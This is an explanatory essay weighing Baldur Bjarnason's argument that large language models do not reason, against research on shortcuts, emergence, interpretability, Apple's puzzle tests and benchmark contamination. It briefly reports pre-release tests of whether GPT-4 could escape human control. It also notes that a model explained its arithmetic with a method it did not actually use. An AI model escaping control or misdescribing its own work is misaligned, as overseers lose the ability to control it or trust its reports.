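# Baldur Bjarnason's skepticism of claims that large language models reason

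## Bjarnason, his book and his claim that language models do not reason

Baldur Bjarnason is an Icelandic web developer and writer who argues that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not reason. He says they recombine patterns from their training text, score well on tests largely because that text already contained the tests, and seem intelligent because users read intelligence into their output. He made most of the case in 2023, in his self-published book *The Intelligence Illusion* and related essays, when debate centered on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He still held this view in May 2026.

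Bjarnason works in Hveragerði, a small town in the south of Iceland, and has been building websites for more than twenty-five years. Make Me CTO's *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media* explains that he has a PhD but no formal education in computer science. He went to the UK around 1999 to study interactive media, and learned to code partly because the people around him weren't interested in how the web worked. Since then he has mostly worked on technical problems in publishing and education, often for non-profits that depend on research grants. He turned his attention to generative AI when GitHub announced Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. He had hoped machine learning might help people find bugs, but he didn't see Copilot doing that.

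Bjarnason calls himself an independent scholar and journalist. His book has a 38-page reference list. Nearly all of his evidence comes from other people's studies, so his lack of a computer science degree matters less than whether he reads those studies correctly.

Bjarnason writes for people who have to decide whether to use generative AI at work, so his claim that language models do not reason is primarily practical advice and only secondarily a theory of mind. The sales page for the second edition of his book, *The Intelligence Illusion*, opens with a boss who has heard about ChatGPT and doesn't want to fall behind, and offers the employee arguments for saying no. He tells readers who want "philosophical musings" to go elsewhere. To check that the book had little jargon, he had his parents read it and then quizzed them. When Make Me a CTO asked why he had left out the environmental impact,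 he answered that managers don't care about it, and that he can speak with authority on business use but not on ethics or the environment.

### The basic terms

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text, the training data, to predict the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. According to Binghamton University's *The LLM Engine*, the model generates an answer by taking the tokens so far, calculating a probability for every token that could come next, and picking one. It repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete. After "The capital of Iceland is", a good model gives "Reykjavík" a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. The University of Central Florida tells its students that the choice always involves probabilities rather than certainty.

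The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In his essay *Artificial General Intelligence and the bird brains of Silicon Valley*, Bjarnason cites estimates of a trillion for GPT-4 and describes a parameter as what passes for a "neuron" in software. He then compares GPT-4 with a bumblebee, which has about half a million neurons, and concludes that the model is easily a million times more complex but still reasons less well. This overstates the gap considerably, because a parameter is closer to the strength of a connection between neurons than to a neuron, and one neuron has many connections. A smaller ratio would still serve his argument that size alone doesn't produce reasoning.

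Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that solves problems across all domains at least as well as people. Bergmann and Downie (2024) point out in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, that there is no consensus on what exactly would qualify. Bjarnason's card *Artificial General Intelligence* defines it without reference to people, as a theoretical AI capable of "adaptive and robust general-purpose problem-solving". A bumblebee goes a long way towards meeting that standard, in his view, while a program that outscores lawyers on the bar exam may not meet it at all. Bjarnason and the AI companies disagree partly because they define AGI differently.

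A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. Daring Fireball's *Apple Researchers Publish Paper on the Limits of Reasoning Models* (2025) quotes a team at Apple, who describe such models as generating "detailed thinking processes before providing answers". The industry's name for these models doesn't settle whether the written steps amount to reasoning, and the blog denies that they do in its own headline. Developers began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, so nothing Bjarnason wrote in 2023 is about them.

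### The texts

The argument is spread over a book in two editions and several shorter pieces:

- 28 April 2023: Bjarnason announces the first edition of *The Intelligence Illusion* (2023), an ebook with the subtitle "A practical guide to the business risks of Generative AI".
- 2 May 2023: the "bird brains" essay, which he cut from chapters two and three of the book. Bjarnason introduced it as 4,700 words on "the biggest risk of generative AI", by which he meant belief in AGI.
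- Early May 2023: "Beware of AI pseudoscience and snake oil", another extract, about the research habits of the AI industry. It appears in Bjarnason's *My writing on AI; the story so far*.
- 24 May 2023: "Generative AI: What You Need To Know", fifteen free cards for a non-technical audience. He reworked them from material for the book, as Bjarnason's announcement of *Generative AI* explains.
- 4 July 2023: "The LLMentalist Effect", which compares chatbots with stage psychics. Bjarnason (2023) called it his theory of the "statistical illusion" that makes the models feel intelligent.
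- Late 2024: the second edition, now with the subtitle "Why generative models are bad for business". It is 40% longer than the first and keeps the chapters on bird brains and on shortcut reasoning. A hardcover followed in November 2025.

"The LLMentalist Effect" has probably travelled furthest. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, called it a "fantastic analysis" a year later, in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*

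### The claim itself

Bjarnason stated his thesis most plainly in a note from 23 September 2023, *Elegant and powerful new result that seriously undermines large language models*. He wrote that "LLMs do not think or reason", that they are not on the path to AGI, and that they are "extremely limited correlation and text synthesis machines". He added that he had been saying so for a while.

The note takes its title from a post by Marcus, and the result it discusses comes from *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). They found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. For example, a model that has learned that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany may fail to name him when asked who the ninth Chancellor was. Marcus reports that the model got none of the reversed questions right when the facts were invented.

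This looks like a very elementary failure, and Marcus took it as one. But Marcus also reports in his post a qualification from Owain Evans, who led the research, which Bjarnason omits from his note. The models reverse the fact correctly when it is in the prompt, the text that the user types in, but fail when they have to recall it from training. The result is therefore good evidence that models store facts from training asymmetrically, and much weaker evidence that they cannot draw inferences from text in the prompt.

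The note also mixes claims that need different kinds of evidence. One is about a model's mechanism (whether it works by correlation), another is about its abilities (whether it can solve an unfamiliar problem, which anyone can test by giving it one), and a third, "not on the path to AGI", is a forecast. Bjarnason moves freely between them. On his card *Shortcut "Reasoning"*, he goes straight from the mechanism (models replay and combine records of earlier reasoning) to a prediction that they "will not be able to handle genuinely new problems". That prediction might be wrong even if he is right about the mechanism.

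In the "bird brains" essay, Bjarnason's working test for reasoning is robustness. He argues that bees cope when somebody changes a puzzle slightly, whereas a language model's apparent reasoning breaks as soon as the user rewords the question. That test can be measured, but elsewhere in the essay he sets the bar in terms that are much harder to test, such as "genuine thought". He was also very sure of his picture of the models. He wrote that it explained everything on record about their behaviour, with "no unexplained corner cases", though the record then ran only to spring 2023.

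He has since applied the verdict to newer models. In *The print edition of The Intelligence Illusion is available for order*, from November 2025, he attributed the book's continuing accuracy to flaws fundamental to the technology's design from the outset. He thought generative models would have needed something completely new to become productive in business, and that American tech companies no longer do that kind of work. In *Have I hardened against LLMs?*, Bjarnason (2026) similarly argues that details vary from version to version but the fundamental issues stay. In both posts he argues from the technology's design and offers no new tests of reasoning in the models of the day. His argument works only if the further training that produces a reasoning model leaves the relevant limits in place, which has to be checked.

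### What the claim does in his wider critique

If language models only reproduce correlations, it is unsafe to let them make any decisions. In "The LLMentalist Effect", Bjarnason compares relying on a chatbot for decisions, rankings or strategy to phoning a psychic for advice. The answers may sound specific to your case, but in his view the model has not reasoned about it.

Bjarnason's examples of the damage don't show whether large language models reason, because none of them involved a model of the ChatGPT kind. On the front page of the cards, *Generative AI*, he lists IBM's Watson, which cost billions and was eventually sold for far less, and the Dutch tax authority's fraud detection system, which led officials to take more than a thousand children from their families. He also mentions a sepsis detection system that American hospitals paid millions for and that did not work. Some of these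 failures were terrible, and they show what can happen when institutions trust a vendor's promises.

Belief in AGI causes harm earlier, at the planning stage. People tend to treat as human whatever they don't understand, especially if it uses language, and talk of AGI encourages this by implying that the software behaves like a person. A manager who thinks of a chatbot as a junior colleague will expect it to fail like one, whereas Bjarnason expects it to fail when someone changes the wording of a request. He considers thinking of the software as a person a major strategic error. His warning is sensible even for someone who rejects his claim that language models do not reason, since a system could reason in some way and still fail in ways that no employee would.

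At the end of the book, Bjarnason connects the illusion of intelligence with automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output over one's own judgement. People end up with worse work than they would have done alone and feel more confident about it. He went much further in 2025, arguing in *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do* that individuals cannot judge these tools by trying them, because the tools trigger too many biases. He adds that research on software and productivity is mostly marketing, and that so much money is involved that one has to assume the bubble affects every study.

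Bjarnason's point about self-testing is fair, since people are often poor judges of whether a tool has helped them. But together his arguments discount nearly all the evidence that could count against him, because he rejects user reports on the grounds of bias and favourable studies on the grounds of the bubble. If he applied the same rule evenly, he would also have to reject some of the research in his own reference list.

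A good part of his critique would still hold if he were wrong about reasoning. Of the second edition's eight chapters on risks, one is about shortcut reasoning, while others cover copyright, biased training data, fabricated facts and poor code. A model that reasons well could still have learned from pirated books. The risk of over-trust, however, depends on how often the output is wrong, and better reasoning would presumably reduce errors.

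His tone has changed more than his thesis. On the introductory card of *Generative AI*, in May 2023, he called language models "a useful innovation" that performs well on many language tasks, but also "very flawed". In the title of an April 2024 post, he wrote that "you absolutely shouldn't be using them", with very few exceptions. The sales page of the second edition has the heading "It's All Bad Parts". Bjarnason says that his view of the technology is roughly what it was in 2023 and that only his view of the industry has hardened. That's true of his claim about reasoning, but it slightly understates how much the rest of his view has changed. When he launched the second edition, he wrote that what little optimism the first had held about the technology's future had proved unwarranted.

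### Why he rejects warnings of catastrophe

Bjarnason thinks the people who warn that AI could destroy humanity have fallen for the sales pitch. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, for criticism that accepts a vendor's claims but finds them frightening instead of hopeful. According to the extract from the "snake oil" essay that he reprints on the book's page, such critics extrapolate "science-fiction disasters from a marketing fantasy". He worries about harm from flawed systems already in use, when people deliberately abuse them or give them jobs they can't do. When he wrote about regulation that spring, he was concerned about what big corporations would do with AI, not about AGI.

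His main example is the testing of GPT-4 before its release, which included tests of whether the model could escape human control and found that it could not. OpenAI described this as a risk worth watching, but Bjarnason thought the company was presenting a failed product as a dangerous one. He granted that the experiment was a bit scary, precisely because the model wasn't intelligent. In his view, connecting an unthinking system to online services is like letting a random-number generator run your thermostat during a once-in-a-century cold snap.

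The thermostat example is a problem for Bjarnason's argument. If an unthinking system can do serious damage once it has access to enough machinery, then showing that models don't reason isn't enough to show that they are safe. Their safety depends on what they can do with that access. The charge of criti-hype also has limits, because it fits critics who believe a press release but doesn't answer those who rely on measured performance or worry about systems that nobody has built yet.

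Bjarnason sees no use in halting development either. In spring 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest models. In *Why I wrote The Intelligence Illusion*, Bjarnason compares the industry to a firm selling Austin Minis, a small British car, as tools for digging drainage ditches. He writes that a Mini would still be no good for ditches after a twenty-year pause in development, and he assumes that the industry will keep making Minis.

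## The argument from how language models work

Bjarnason's central argument starts from the way developers build a language model. He sets it out in the "bird brains" essay, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A language model stores correlations between the tokens in its training text, and nothing more.
2. When its output looks like reasoning, the model is replaying and recombining written records of other people's reasoning.
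3. The replay depends on the wording, so it breaks when somebody rephrases the question.
4. Real reasoning survives small changes to a problem, as it does in bees.
5. Language models therefore do not reason.

The claims about rewording and bees would support the conclusion by themselves if they held for every model. The claims about correlation and replay explain why the failures happen, and why a bigger model won't fix them, only if a system made of correlations cannot also reason. Bjarnason assumes this but doesn't argue for it.

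### Stochastic parrots and fragile answers

Bjarnason opens the essay with a passage from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and "parrot" refers to repeating phrases without understanding them. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

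Bender had made the underlying argument a year earlier with Alexander Koller, in a paper that Bjarnason also cites. They imagined a clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict the replies. The octopus can keep up small talk. But when an islander being attacked by a bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has no idea what a stick is.

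This argument is about meaning, the link between words and the world. Reasoning does not always require a complete link, since anyone can infer "all A are C" from "all A are B" and "all B are C" without knowing what the letters stand for. A model might therefore lack meaning in Bender's sense and still draw valid inferences, and Bjarnason needs a further argument to rule that out.

Bjarnason looks for evidence in studies of shortcuts. On his card about them, he describes an image classifier for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that had learned to detect whether the patient was lying down, because the sicker patients were. For language models, he cites *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), in which Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT had to pick which of two statements connected a reason to a claim. In one item,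 the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement was that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that they all do.

BERT's best score was 77%, three points below that of untrained people. Niven and Kao then found that words such as "not" predicted the correct option often enough to account for this score. For each item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer swapped, so that those words no longer predicted the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

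The result clearly shows that a high score can come from something irrelevant to the problem. But Bjarnason cites it to support a much bigger claim, that the mechanism is "entirely correlative from the ground up", which one model's shortcut on one test can't establish.

Bjarnason's evidence about ChatGPT itself is *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 paper by Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz. They tested whether the model gave the same answer after they reworded the input without changing its meaning, or swapped the order of two sentences it was comparing. The model often changed its answer, although they thought its grasp of language was better than that of earlier models. Bjarnason overgeneralized this finding when he wrote that the apparent reasoning breaks "as soon as" the user rewords the prompt.

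Both studies concern older models, BERT and the ChatGPT of early 2023, but the worry about shortcuts remains. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models can also do well on carefully designed visual puzzles by using surface features, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

### Bees, size and sudden jumps

Bjarnason thinks reasoning comes with being an animal, which includes having hormones and senses. Species with more neurons tend to reason better, though unevenly, and even very simple animals can reason to some degree. A bumblebee, for example, can solve a puzzle and teach other bees the solution. In his view, neither a language model's network nor the internet will start to reason just because it gets big enough.

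By Bjarnason's figures, GPT-3 has 350,000 parameters for every neuron in a bumblebee. It is fairer to compare parameters with synapses, the connections between neurons. The FlyWire project's 2024 map of a fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, or about 360 per neuron. If a bumblebee's half a million neurons are about as well connected, they have roughly 180 million synapses, and GPT-3 has about a thousand parameters for each one. This estimate is crude, and a synapse is more complicated than a single number, but counting synapses instead of neurons still removes most of the difference in size.

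A thousandfold difference is still enough for his point about size, but developers don't rely on size alone. They repeatedly adjust all those parameters to reduce the model's errors, and nobody trains the internet this way. The essay's opening also weakens his conclusion that reasoning depends on how animals are built, because there he praises birds for matching mammals with brains of a different design ("Similar capabilities; different structure"). He again cites Jang and Lukasiewicz for his claim that bees cope where GPT-4 fails, but he cites no experiment that gave bees and a language model comparable problems.

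Evidence supported the belief in sudden jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero up to about 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply.

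In a footnote, Bjarnason answers with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. They argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰:

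| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The left column rises in equal steps, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct token, the curves for arithmetic became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

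This is a good reply to anyone who expects general intelligence to appear suddenly at a certain size. It doesn't bear on whether models reason, because a model that gets 95% of tokens right solves more problems than one that gets 80%, whatever the shape of the curve. Smooth improvement even resembles Bjarnason's description of animals, whose reasoning he says differs by degree. In *Language Models*, another of his cards, he grants that model "reasoning" (his quotation marks) seems to improve with size.

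### What next-token prediction leaves open

The most direct reply to Bjarnason is that the training task doesn't determine what a model computes. Training favors good predictions of the next token, however the model makes them. After "36 + 59 =", a model might produce 95 because the sum was in its training text or because its parameters perform addition. If a sum is too rare to memorize, the model has to add to get it right.

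In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked for such computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something like a word or a place, and traced how these influenced one another. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it had used the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

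The researchers also found something like planning. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before it began the second, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the second line with a different rhyming word.

When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Bjarnason would predict that explanation, since it repeats how people write about addition. The calculation fits his account less well, because the model didn't use the method it described.

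Anthropic was studying its own product, and its researchers said their tools gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin is also very short. Bjarnason could still call all of this correlation, because training built it out of patterns in text, but "correlation" would then include intermediate steps and some looking ahead, and he would need another argument to conclude that the models don't reason.

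### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models write out many of their steps, so researchers can check them. In the best-known test, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. They avoided the usual mathematics benchmarks, partly because models may have seen those problems in training.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. A program checked every move. The researchers compared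 Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. They collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On hard puzzles, both kinds of model had zero accuracy, and the reasoning models reached that point at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Close to that point, they also began to write less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference.

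Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web. If so, the models did better on puzzles they had seen before, which is Bjarnason's view.

However, part of the River Crossing test was impossible to solve. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that six or more pairs can never cross in a boat that holds three. Apple's team dropped those cases but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. The model had little trouble with three pairs, or with a hundred when the boat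 held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

The Hanoi result holds up better. Lawsen argued that models cut their answers short because the lists of moves get too long. Similarly, Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that with ten disks DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and looked for a shortcut. This may explain why the models write less on the hardest puzzles, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also removed the length problem by having Gemini produce just a few moves at a time, and it still had difficulty at about eight disks.

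Lawsen also reported that several models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with fifteen disks, though from only a few trials. This does little to weaken Bjarnason's case, because the program is a textbook exercise and the training data must contain many copies of it.

Much of the Hanoi collapse is probably due to errors compounding over many moves, as Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan argue in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025). The arithmetic is the same as in the ten-token example. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks almost never. Its score drops sharply even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine puzzles, gives a similar explanation for Hanoi. Compounding errors don't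 explain the whole collapse, however, because Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

Engineers can also work around such errors. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits the job into single moves and chooses each by a vote among repeated answers. It completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake, though the voting contributed at least as much to this result as the model did.

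The behavior of OpenAI's o4-mini was more telling when Khan and colleagues let it write and run code. Without tools, the model had called some solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible. With them, it tried a plan for twenty pairs, found through its own simulation that the plan failed, and switched to one that worked. Apple's researchers object that using tools doesn't prove understanding, just as a student who integrates with software hasn't shown that they know calculus. But the model also had to replace its failed plan, and though this is only one case, revising a failed plan is a good part of what people ordinarily mean by reasoning.

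Goedecke objects that many people couldn't write out a thousand Hanoi moves without a slip, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Apple's results are decent evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long procedures. But Bjarnason claims that the models don't reason at all, and a limit on the number of steps they can complete doesn't show that.

### Whether right answers show reasoning

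Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who earlier led Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI" paper, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. Bubeck has an obvious stake in the matter, but he also said it would be interesting to revisit the results. By then an OpenAI reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The researchers in the essay accept that such models can get hard things right but disagree about what that proves.

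Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University doubts that the written steps are reasoning. When his laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model's performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. Other researchers found that between 30% and 60% of the steps barely affected the answers to mathematics questions, and that rows of dots could replace written steps under some conditions. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the steps to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

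Kambhampati's argument is the closest to an up-to-date version of Bjarnason's, and it is more careful. He says that the models work, and he considers the question open. His experiments give good reason not to read the written steps as a record of how the model found its answer. They don't rule out that it reasoned, because the useful computation may happen in internal activity that the text misdescribes, as happened when Claude added 36 and 59. It is also hard to explain a proof that nobody had written before as retrieval, even approximate retrieval.

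Mitchell has a more practical concern. She wants models to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust them when their answers are hard to check. Tal Linzen of New York University, who co-wrote one of the 2019 shortcut studies in Bjarnason's footnotes, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. A manager deciding whether to use one of these models could reasonably ask for the same.

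Bjarnason seems to have stayed out of this debate. A short search turned up nothing by him from 2024 to 2026 on reasoning models or on Apple's paper. He mentions neither in his post, first published in February 2026, on whether his views had hardened.

At least one part of Bjarnason's 2023 essay needs revising. He contrasted animals, which learn by trial and error, with models, which only process records of other people's experience. Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, often in mathematics or programming, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. This is a narrow form of trial and error, and it ends when training does. Bjarnason also wrote that a model, unlike a brain, doesn't change as it is used. That is still true of a reasoning model's parameters while it works on an answer.

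## The argument that test scores come from contaminated training data

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it emphasized the model's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. Bjarnason, who doubts that language models reason, attributes these results to data contamination, meaning that the training data already contained the tests. He had joked about this in *Common types of “AI beats humans at X” studies*: "We benchmarked the AI on tests in its training data".

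Bjarnason made the contamination claim in two forms, and only the weaker one leaves room for some reasoning. In the "snake oil" essay, he wrote that GPT-4's performance in exams and benchmarks "seems to be mostly down to training data contamination", a passage he still quotes on the sales page of the second edition. On his card about shortcuts, he made the stronger claim that success on standardized tests seems to be "entirely" due to exams, practice questions and documentation in the training data. The same card contains his prediction about genuinely new problems.

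### How leaked questions raise a score

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people post exam questions, answers and discussions. A model trained on a question and its answer may simply reproduce the answer.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and 60 of them leaked into the training data. The model gets 95% of the leaked questions right, which is 57, and 50% of the others, which is 20. It scores 77. But a model could also score 77 with no leaked questions at all, or by memorizing 77 answers and failing everything else:

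| Leaked questions | Right among the leaked | Right among the rest | Score | Expected on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to count | 77 of 100 | 77 | 77% |
| 60 | 57 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 77 | 50% |
| 77 | 77 of 77 | 0 of 23 | 77 | 0% |

Nobody can tell these models apart by their scores. Fresh questions of the same difficulty separate them immediately.

The table also helps define Bjarnason's words "entirely" and "mostly". If a score of 77 comes entirely from contamination, the model should get nothing right on fresh questions, apart from lucky guesses. If it comes mostly from contamination, the model's score on fresh questions should fall below 38.5. In the middle row, more than half the questions leaked, but contamination added only 27 points, about a third of the score. So finding many leaked questions isn't enough to show that a score comes even mostly from contamination.

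### The Codeforces test

Bjarnason's main source is *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a March 2023 AI Snake Oil post by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. Their evidence comes from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions and regularly publishes new problems. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He had pointed out that the model solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different times in 2021, and GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. It had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link.

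This matches the bottom row of the table, where the score drops to zero on fresh questions. But OpenAI had never advertised the score on older questions. It had tested GPT-4 on recent Codeforces problems and published the very poor result, so the clearest known case of contamination didn't inflate the company's own figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't repeat the test for the legal and medical exams because they couldn't cleanly sort those questions by date. They thought it unlikely that OpenAI had avoided contamination, and they called its method of checking "superficial and sloppy". OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each test question and searched the training data for them, which would miss a copy with different names and numbers. But they also wrote that they couldn't be certain. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still said of the legal and medical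 tests that "we can't be sure".

Their post also contains some evidence against contamination. In a footnote, they infer that OpenAI used a new bar exam from the fact that it had outside help preparing one. In an update, they mention that researchers from Microsoft and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on medical questions from behind a paywall, which the model is less likely to have memorized. Bjarnason mentions neither point, though he may not have seen them. The newsletter version of the post left out the footnotes by mistake.

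"Mostly" therefore goes further than his source, which didn't estimate how much of any exam score came from contamination. "Entirely" is a much stronger claim, and it is probably wrong for the bar exam.

Narayanan and Kapoor considered contamination the smaller problem. Their main objection was that exams designed for people don't measure the same thing in a machine. A model has been trained on so many similar questions that it can answer with "a much shallower level of reasoning" than a human candidate, and lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. This objection would apply even if the exam were new. It is a better argument for Bjarnason's readers, who want to know whether a model can do a job, but it assumes that the model does some reasoning.

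### Later measurements

In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) studied the Codeforces observation systematically. They collected about 8,100 Codeforces problems and more than 800 from Project Euler, a website of difficult mathematical puzzles. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. They then checked whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better on the problems that appeared more often, allowing for difficulty.

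GPT-4 did better on problems that were mentioned more often on GitHub, but only if they dated from before its training cutoff. For those problems, each step up on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions went with 4.5% higher odds of success on Codeforces and 47.8% higher odds on Project Euler. If the odds were even, a 47.8% increase would raise the chance of success from 50% to about 60%. Roberts and colleagues found no significant relationship for problems from after the cutoff. That is strong evidence of contamination, because popularity on GitHub should help only if the model trained on the pages that mentioned the problems.

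Neither model solved any Project Euler problem from after the cutoff. This is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because the puzzles are meant for people who write a program to compute the answer, and Roberts and colleagues asked the models for the answer alone. Few mathematicians could do that. On Codeforces, where the models did write programs, GPT-4 still passed some of the test cases for new problems and did worse on the ones that people find harder. Roberts and colleagues concluded that contamination affected the results but was not the only cause.

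Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took the more direct approach of writing new questions. The established benchmark, GSM8k, consists of school word problems. Their new version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems in the same style, written by people without any help from AI. To compare difficulty, they gave volunteers fifteen minutes on each set, and the volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

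Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The scores of the leading models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, barely changed. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorization, but the correlation was modest. Even Phi-2, a small model whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. For school arithmetic, then, contamination accounted for only a small part of the scores.

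*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), which makes a case similar to Bjarnason's, reports a much larger drop. On the science benchmark SciEval, GPT-4 got 65% of the public physics questions right but only 26% of freshly generated ones. If the two sets were equally hard, contamination would explain 60% of the score on the public questions, and "mostly" would be correct. But Fodor doesn't report checking this, so some of the drop may be because the new questions were harder.

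GSM1k has a different weakness. Its writers worked from examples of the old problems, so the new ones are the same kind of exercise. A model could do well on them because it had practiced that kind of exercise thousands of times.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (February 2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how much such practice helps. They searched the training data of Olmo3, a small model whose developers publish that data, for "semantic duplicates", texts that restate a test question in different words and that the usual filters miss. The search covered 1% of the main training text and all the data from later training stages. They found such duplicates for 77.5% of the Codeforces problems in their test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginner programming tasks. The data also contained about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic,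 a logic benchmark, word for word.

They also trained the model on half of a set of 250 murder mysteries. Its accuracy on that half rose from 66% to 88%, and on the other half, which it had not seen, to 87%. On a different set of detective stories it stayed at about 28%. The model had become much better at this benchmark without becoming a better detective. (Programming was an exception, as training on rewritten versions of one benchmark also raised the score on another, from 55% to 67%.)

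With a more realistic 500 near-duplicates among 10,000 training examples, the model solved 66% of the mysteries that had near-duplicates in the training data and 54% of the others. A model trained only on clean data solved 50%. When the experiment was repeated with a second model, it did no better on the mysteries without near-duplicates than a version trained only on clean data.

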